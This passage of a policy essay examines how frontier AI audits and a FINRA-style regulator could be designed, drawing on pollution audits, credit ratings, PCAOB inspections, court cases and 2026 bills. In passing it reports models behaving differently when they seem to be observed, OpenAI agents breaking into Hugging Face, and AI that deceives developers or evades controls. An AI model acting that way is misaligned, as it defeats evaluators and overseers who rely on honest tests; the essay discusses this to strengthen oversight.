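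Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), while the back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new rules then cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

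A rough calculation shows why the old terms corrupted the reports. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for eight more years. If an honest failing grade adds a 50 percent chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor an expected $8 million. If a false pass has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million in fines and lost business, the expected cost of lying is only $1 million. Detection alone would make honesty worthwhile only if the chance of discovery rose to 40 percent. If the client can't dismiss the auditor, honesty no longer costs the auditor $8 million, and even a 5 percent chance of discovery is a reason to tell the truth.

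The trial changed all the parts at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. They seem to work together, because independent pay removes an auditor's reason to lie and back-checks give the auditor a reason to work carefully.

The results carry over to AI only in part. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, and an auditor assigned to one at random might never see it again. The accord covers six companies, so an auditor who wanted future work would have reason to avoid a reputation for strictness among them, even if none could dismiss it directly. A back-check is also simpler for a chimney than for a language model. The law set a numerical limit and a technician could measure the dust again, but for some AI dangers, nobody has agreed on what to measure.

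### Who paid for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase occurred on bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where S&P had the most to gain from leniency. This is strong evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, though it can't show which ratings were more accurate.

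The consequences were much larger in the market for mortgage securities, bonds backed by pools of home loans. A few investment banks brought the rating agencies much of this business and could take it to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, found that Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them.

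Some of this was honest error, because the agencies' models relied on a period in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. But Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 complex securities, most of them built from other debts, and found that one leading agency often rated a larger share of a security triple-A than its own model supported. Securities that did worse in the model got larger adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, a pattern that a bad model alone would not produce.

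In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate such securities, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC published its study in 2012 without adopting the system.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB's inspections offer evidence on a different remedy, in which the client still pays the auditor but a public body re-examines some of the auditor's work. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

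Some foreign governments refused to admit inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used these refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, looking at auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profit figures after the board began inspecting a company's auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

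These measures are indirect because researchers usually can't tell whether an audit was right, whereas the Gujarat team could check by measuring the dust. Still, the studies suggest that rechecking audits helps even when the audited company still pays the auditor.

Inspections also work better when auditors don't know in advance which audits will be checked. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people who worked at the board or had recently left it. Its staff then reviewed those files again. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI auditor that knew which of its tests someone would repeat could likewise go back over just those tests.

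### Choosing, paying and re-checking an AI auditor

At a minimum, the six companies could give the board committee, rather than the managers who want to release a model, the power to hire and dismiss the auditor. Public companies already do this for financial audits. It would protect the auditor from pressure by those managers but not from pressure by the company as a whole, because the board also has a duty to shareholders, and most of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other people.

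A stronger arrangement would follow the Gujarat model. The companies would pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controls would assign auditors from a list of qualified firms. The body would exclude anyone who had recently consulted for the company being audited. Random assignment might be too crude for so few companies and auditors with such varied skills, but the body could draw by lot among the firms qualified for a given job. The fee should be large enough for thorough work and not depend on the result.

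A drawback of rotation is that a new auditor needs time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. The Government Accountability Office studied compulsory rotation of financial audit firms in 2003 and concluded that it might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, partly because of the knowledge lost at each change. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with no early dismissal except for misconduct, would keep most of the benefit of rotation, because the auditor would know from the start that a favorable report could not win it another term.

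Someone else should then repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests without warning. CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could do this with fewer people than a full audit would take. If the results differed, the two teams would have to find out why before anyone blamed the auditor, since small changes in setup can change a model's score. An auditor that repeatedly missed problems would come off the list.

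None of this works unless auditors have enough access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless as none and that auditors mainly need access to people. Daily work with Astra helped OpenAI's staff notice a problem that outside testers had missed. An auditor should therefore be able to interview engineers without managers present, run its own tests on unreleased models, and read incident reports and the records of all tests, including failed ones. An auditor who saw only the test records that the developer selected would be as dependent on the firm as Peregrine's auditors were.

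Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's risk staff and a right to publish. That would solve much of the access problem. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed by Krywko, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," because evaluators who share an office with employees may become reluctant to criticize them. Fixed terms would help, as would having people who never work in the building do the repeat tests.

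Amodei would also let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from the published findings, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Some removals are necessary, since publishing a report that explained how to break into a company's systems would be dangerous. But the developer shouldn't make the final decision about what counts as sensitive. An outside official with security clearance could do that, and the report could state how many passages were removed and what they were about.

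A model can also behave differently for an auditor. In August Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied whom the models appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when the model has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could reasonably check records of ordinary use to see whether the test results were typical, and also run deliberate tests for dangers that no customer had yet triggered.

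The six companies could write most of these terms into the contracts they have promised to sign by December 31. Before taking the job, an auditor could insist on a fixed term, full access and the right to publish. But unless Congress passes one of the bills that would require audits, a company that disliked the terms could look for an auditor that didn't ask for them.

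## Proposals for a FINRA-style regulator for AI, and the legal limits on it

The September accord lets each AI company choose its own auditor and write the standard for the audit. Earlier in 2026, several people in industry and government had proposed a permanent regulator modeled on FINRA. Industry would pay for it, a federal agency would supervise it, and the most advanced models might eventually need to pass its tests before going on sale. By December no such regulator existed, and the main bills in Congress took a different approach.

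### What Hassabis, Google and the Treasury secretary proposed

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for an American standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to hire leading researchers and run large-scale tests. The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models, then work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test those models for dangers such as hacking ability and help with biological weapons.

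Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that developers can't tune their models to pass them. He says the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

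Google, which owns Google DeepMind, had asked for less a month earlier. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. At first, each developer would write its own safety framework and could hire an auditor once a year to check its compliance. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Common standards, and audits against them, would come later.

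Until those standards exist, this is self-certification with a weak yearly audit. Auditors would receive a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. The company could respond to their findings before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Google wants these limits to protect trade secrets and to keep security findings away from people who could misuse them. But an auditor who works from a fixed list can't easily notice what the list leaves out. Madoff got through his 2007 examination partly by choosing which genuine bank statements FINRA saw.

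The government's plan was vaguer. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies disliked the government's improvised restrictions on new models. Both industries would have helped set the safety standards. Including banks would give some of the AI companies' customers a say in the standards, but not people who could be harmed by a model they never bought. It was unclear from the story what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

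The SEC is an odd choice to supervise tests for biological weapons, and other federal agencies also oversee self-regulatory organizations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises the private body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, and the CFTC oversees the NFA. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) overlooks both when it describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them.

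### Thomas's more detailed design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, made the case for such a body in April 2026, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, so developers need rules that bind all of them at once. In July, he detailed how the body would run.

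**Membership.** Any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. The supervising agency would update this threshold, because existing members would have an incentive to set it in their own favor.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar majority now, although FINRA has asked the SEC for permission to reverse it. Developers would elect the industry governors. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. Only the board could remove a governor.

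That last rule gives the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to check it. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, three industry votes could block any independent candidate. Thomas reasonably wants governors whom the companies respect, but the companies could also reject anyone they expected to be strict.

The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, its board would approve them, and the agency would have the final say. Thomas expects that an SRO under no pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. So he would let the agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. FERC can make such a demand but can't punish a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises.

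**Enforcement.** A separate staff would test models and audit how developers train and monitor them. Models, including those used only by the developer's employees, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. The SRO would handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra testing. The agency could also act against a developer directly, and would concentrate on major violations that called for a large fine or the suspension of a released model. Appeals would follow the same route as at FINRA.

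**Funding.** A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the regulator, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer, so a staff of 200 would cost around $200 million a year. He hopes the levy will dilute any one developer's influence over the budget. However, Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models, so at least one supervised company would still pay the levy. His other safeguard, a minimum and maximum levy set by statute, would probably protect the budget better.

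Foreign developers would have to meet the SRO's requirements but would get no vote. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version in use. The agency would keep a registry of models that anyone can download and that had passed its tests, and a company deploying one would attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Even this strict design relies on self-certification where the regulator can't easily check.

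The proposals divide the main powers as follows:

| | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The standards body, consulting developers at first | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Google | Each developer at first, then the FARO | Developers, with yearly checks by auditors they hire | Not spelled out; the developer attests before release |
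| Bessent plan | AI and financial firms would have a role | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thomas | The SRO, with the agency's approval | The SRO's enforcement staff | The SRO, because a model must pass its tests; the agency can suspend models after release |

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high salaries, industry money and faster procedures, but argues that in practice Congress does this only for SROs. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of public companies, is a partial counterexample. Google's paper lists it alongside FINRA, but the SEC appoints its board, with no vote by accounting firms, and fees on industry fund the organization. Congress could copy that arrangement for AI without giving developers any votes.

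### Where the idea stands in December 2026

The White House drafted an executive order to create an SRO for companies with the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. No agency supervises the accord signed in September.

An executive order could have started part of Thomas's plan. He suggested that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can shield agreements among companies from antitrust law, to sponsor a voluntary SRO. The government could then have limited its AI purchases to developers that followed the SRO's standards. Compulsory membership and binding rules would have needed a statute.

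The companies also disagree about the form a regulator should take. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with that of Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day. In September a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies," set binding standards. Thomas could answer that his agency would have final approval of every rule, but the developers would still write the first draft, and a busy agency tends to work from the draft it receives.

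### A regulator with a dozen members

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms, while Thomas expects an AI regulator to have perhaps a dozen members. He sees the small number as an advantage because the supervising agency could watch each developer closely, whereas a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But FINRA did examine Madoff's firm regularly and still missed the fraud.

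A small membership also removes one of the original reasons for self-regulation, the cost of opening many more SEC offices. A government tester could visit every frontier developer without branch offices. The remaining argument for self-regulation is that a private body can pay more and move faster. That argument has some force, but Britain's AISI, a government body, designed the hardest test yet of OpenAI's hacking models, so a government can evidently attract at least some of the experts it needs.

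The safeguards in Thomas's plan also depend on a capable government. He wants a private regulator because the government lacks expertise, yet he relies on a federal agency that could write good rules if the SRO failed to. In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, an SRO becomes strict only if the government can credibly step in. Thomas would build the agency around CAISI's model testers, which makes the threat of intervention more believable. But if those testers could take over from the SRO, they may be able to do much of its work already.

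Penalties also become harder to use. When FINRA expels a broker, the customers can move to one of thousands of competitors. If an AI regulator suspended the models of one of the three or four largest developers, hospitals, banks and government offices could lose tools they use every day, and many of them would complain to Congress. Knowing this, the developer might take the regulator's warnings less seriously. Lighter penalties, such as a restriction on one dangerous capability, would be more credible because the regulator could impose them with less disruption.

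The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis suggested might prevent a disaster, but an agreement among a few competitors to release new products less often might also let them charge more for the old ones. Antitrust law normally forbids such agreements, which is why Thomas wants an exception for safety. The Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide without an express agreement among all of them, even though there were far more of them than there are leading AI labs. An antitrust exception should therefore cover only slowdowns that a government agency has approved, with the reasons and the end date made public.

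### Would developers police one another?

An SRO would work better if its members wanted to catch each other's mistakes. In *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (2011), law professor Saule Omarova examined when an industry has that incentive. One of her examples is nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities feared that another accident at any plant could threaten all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. Omarova thought the financial industry lacked this sense of shared fate, and that reform would have to create it before self-regulation could serve the public.

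Whether developers share an interest in preventing disasters depends on who would bear the losses. Suppose that inspecting a competitor would cost a developer $20 million a year and cut the competitor's annual chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a disaster would lead the government to shut down the whole industry, at a cost of $10 billion to the inspecting company, the inspections would save that company an expected $100 million a year. If the government would instead punish only the competitor, and the inspecting company would gain $2 billion of its business, the inspections would cost $20 million a year and reduce the company's expected gains by another $20 million. A company that cared only about money would not inspect its competitor in the second case.

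The events of 2026 partly fit both cases. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June and pressed OpenAI to change its Sol model before release, so official alarm did spread from one company to another. The FTC subpoenaed both. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to a competitor. Some of the companies' safety frameworks even create the opposite of a shared fate, because they allow a developer to relax its own commitments if others fail to match them.

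Most nuclear utilities served separate regions, so they also had less to gain from each other's trouble than frontier developers, who compete for the same customers. Thomas hopes this rivalry will aid enforcement, since each developer would want the SRO to enforce the rules that burden its competitors most. The NASD's dealers, however, used that kind of enforcement mainly against smaller rivals and seldom against each other.

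A law could create a shared fate artificially. Under one proposal that Thomas discusses, developers that joined a certified private body would be protected from lawsuits, but all of them could lose that protection if one member had a safety failure. He objects that peer pressure would be too weak in bodies with few members, but small groups may find it easier to watch one another. The greater difficulty is that the government might hesitate to punish every leading AI company at once, and the members would expect this.

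### Splitting the regulator into parts

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept the FINRA idea but would divide the regulator's work. They compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before 2008. Under their proposal, AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software, but only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested." Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research group RAND, would evaluate the models.

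The comparison with credit ratings is only partly fair. A bond issuer could take its business to another agency, but a company can't leave a regulator that the law requires it to join. Companies would more likely influence the regulator through its board and budget. Paying for the standards with outside money would reduce that influence, but the money would be hard to find. Thomas chose an industry levy because he considers funding from Congress unstable, and charities may be unwilling to pay for a regulator of some of the world's richest companies.

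Nguyen and colleagues also identify problems that FINRA never faced. A test that shows how to attack a power grid is a security secret, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. They propose giving ratings to the public, detailed findings to the developer and classified details to cleared officials. They want any agreement to tie the companies' funding to the body's access to their models, including those used only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

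They are most cautious about measurement. Because frontier models change after a test and nobody has a settled method for assessing them, they recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously instead of certifying one model on one day. This would avoid false precision, but it would also move the regulator closer to Google's procedural audits, which a company can pass while releasing a dangerous model. Repeated tests of the models would still be necessary, even if the regulator treated the results as provisional.

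A Cato Institute essay goes further and proposes chartering several specialized bodies. A private evaluator for cybersecurity would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for all the evaluators. Each supervising agency would know its subject, and the government could compare evaluators to see which ones missed problems.

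This arrangement suits biology and hacking better than loss of control. No existing agency specializes in AI systems that deceive their developers, so that danger could end up being no evaluator's responsibility. The Hugging Face break-in began as a hacking test and became a failure of control, and it is unclear which evaluator would have been responsible. Splitting the work would also spread a small number of experts across several bodies. The essay acknowledges that developers might choose the more lenient evaluator. The federal minimum would limit this if CAISI could tell when an evaluator had applied it badly.

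### How much power the law lets a private regulator have

The private nondelegation doctrine allows Congress to use private bodies as helpers but not to give them unsupervised government power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a later law because a federal commission could approve, reject or change the prices that producers' boards proposed.

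The most important recent case about FINRA, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, concerns whether it can expel a member before the SEC reviews the decision. FINRA accused Alpine, a broker, of violating an earlier disciplinary order and sought to expel it through a fast procedure. Alpine could have asked the SEC to review the decision, but the expulsion could have put it out of business before the review ended. In November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that expelling Alpine before SEC review was probably unconstitutional. The court let FINRA continue its hearing but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had run out. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

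The *Alpine* ruling was preliminary and did not strike down FINRA. Its reasoning matters for AI because a failed safety test could have much the same effect as expulsion from FINRA. If the law forbids developers to sell a model that has not passed, a private body's failing grade keeps that model off the market. A court that followed *Alpine* might require a government official to review the failure before it took full effect.

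The litigation over horse racing concerns how much control over rules and enforcement the government must keep when a private body regulates an industry. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces safety and anti-doping rules under the FTC. At first the FTC could reject a rule only if the rule conflicted with the statute. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that this gave the authority too much power, and Congress responded by also letting the FTC change the rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

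In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended system for writing rules but rejected the one for enforcement, because the authority could investigate people, bring cases and impose penalties before the FTC could step in. The Eighth Circuit upheld the law the same year. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both decisions and told the two courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case the Court had upheld a telecommunications subsidy program that a private company helps run, because the company advises the government agency and the agency makes the decisions.

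Thomas's design would probably meet most of these objections. Under it, the agency would approve every rule and could write its own and enforce the rules directly, as the SEC can with brokers. The weakest part is the test a model must pass before release, because the SRO's staff would first decide whether the model passes and the developer would then have to appeal.

Another constitutional objection would be harder to satisfy without changing the plan. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials exercise executive power without the appointment by the president or an agency head that the Constitution requires. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If courts agreed, FINRA itself would have to change, but *Alpine* did not settle the question and FINRA still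 operates.

Thomas sees the same feature as an advantage. He wants a private board that the president can't dismiss because, he writes, the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Letting an agency appoint the board, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's, would answer much of Morgan's objection but would also restore the political control Thomas wants to avoid.

### Can lawful control also be fast?

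Supporters want a private regulator largely because it could change its tests as quickly as the models change. But the law requires government control, which takes time. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns in a paper that advocates of audited self-regulation may not fully acknowledge its recurring failures and the constitutional barriers to it, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). According to the Cato Institute essay, a loosely supervised private body exercises public power without enough accountability, while a tightly supervised one acquires the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Brokers' self-regulation has followed the second path since 1975, as the SEC has gained more control over it.

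Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes go through public comment first and often take a few months. In April Thomas proposed treating updates to AI tests as minor changes. In July he wrote that the doctrine forbids any SRO rule from taking effect without government approval, which is hard to reconcile with immediate updates. The agency could address this by approving in advance a rule listing which parts of a test the SRO may change by itself. The rule could let the SRO replace questions that had leaked online, but not lower a passing score.

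Decisions about individual models are harder, because someone has to decide whether a model can be sold during an appeal. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be critically dangerous. If a regulator failed such a model and the government took 60 days to review the result, keeping the model off the market would cost the developer two months of sales based only on a private body's decision. Allowing sales during the review could make the review pointless. In *Alpine* the court preferred to leave the broker in business during the review, but a broker's customers can recover some of their losses later, unlike the victims of a biological weapon.

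The Cato essay recommends that Congress settle this in the statute, with fixed deadlines for review and a rule on whether a developer may release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. It also recommends that a federal agency either make the decisions to block a model or penalize a developer, or promptly review them before they take effect. The private body could still move quickly on research and testing, where the law allows it, and would slow down only for the decisions that most resemble government action. The agency would need people on call who could review a technical decision within days, but the main argument for a private regulator was that the government lacks this expertise.

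### The bills in Congress

Three bills or drafts are now competing in Congress, and Anthropic has privately circulated a fourth text. None of the four would set up an SRO in which developers write binding rules for each other. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three congressional texts would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who sets the standards and who does the testing.

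| | Who sets safety standards | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standards | Independent verification organizations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, through licensing | Independent verification organizations | The government, which must approve each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
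| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; Commerce may not set them | Evaluators who vouch for their own qualifications | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It grew out of a longer draft that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety. Bullock still thought that draft would do more harm than good, because it would have overridden many state AI laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

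Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its market for private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom said the verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes," according to Capitol Releases. Accountability for outcomes works well when bad outcomes are common enough to compare verifiers' records. A verifier that wrongly passed a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe could have a perfect record for years. The government would have to repeat some of the tests to find out which verifiers were careless.

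Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before each release. This is direct licensing, even though private organizations would do the testing. The bill would also give a legal basis to what the Trump administration has been doing informally.

The SAFE AI Act would rely least on private bodies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on November 19, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to December 2. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office. Brokers, however, have policed themselves under the SEC since 1939. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, giving them a financial reason to look for dangers that no test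 covers.

The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. That could achieve the slowdown Hassabis wants without requiring competitors to agree on it among themselves. Government evaluators who work inside a company could come to sympathize with it, as Lilian Edwards warned outside auditors might, although the company would not be paying them. A more immediate problem is that most of the measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the bill became law in March 2027, the wait would last until September 2028.

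Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, would make blocking a model much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer and its users, but the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

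Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would prevent bonuses for passing, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" because they would not need a license.

Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department forced it to disable Fable 5 without first getting a court's approval. But a company that fears arbitrary orders could ask for a quick hearing after an emergency order instead of requiring the government to win in court before acting. The draft is also very different from the agency that Amodei wanted in July. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the parts that override state laws and suggested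 that later proposals would address some other objections.

Of the three congressional texts, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and its one Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
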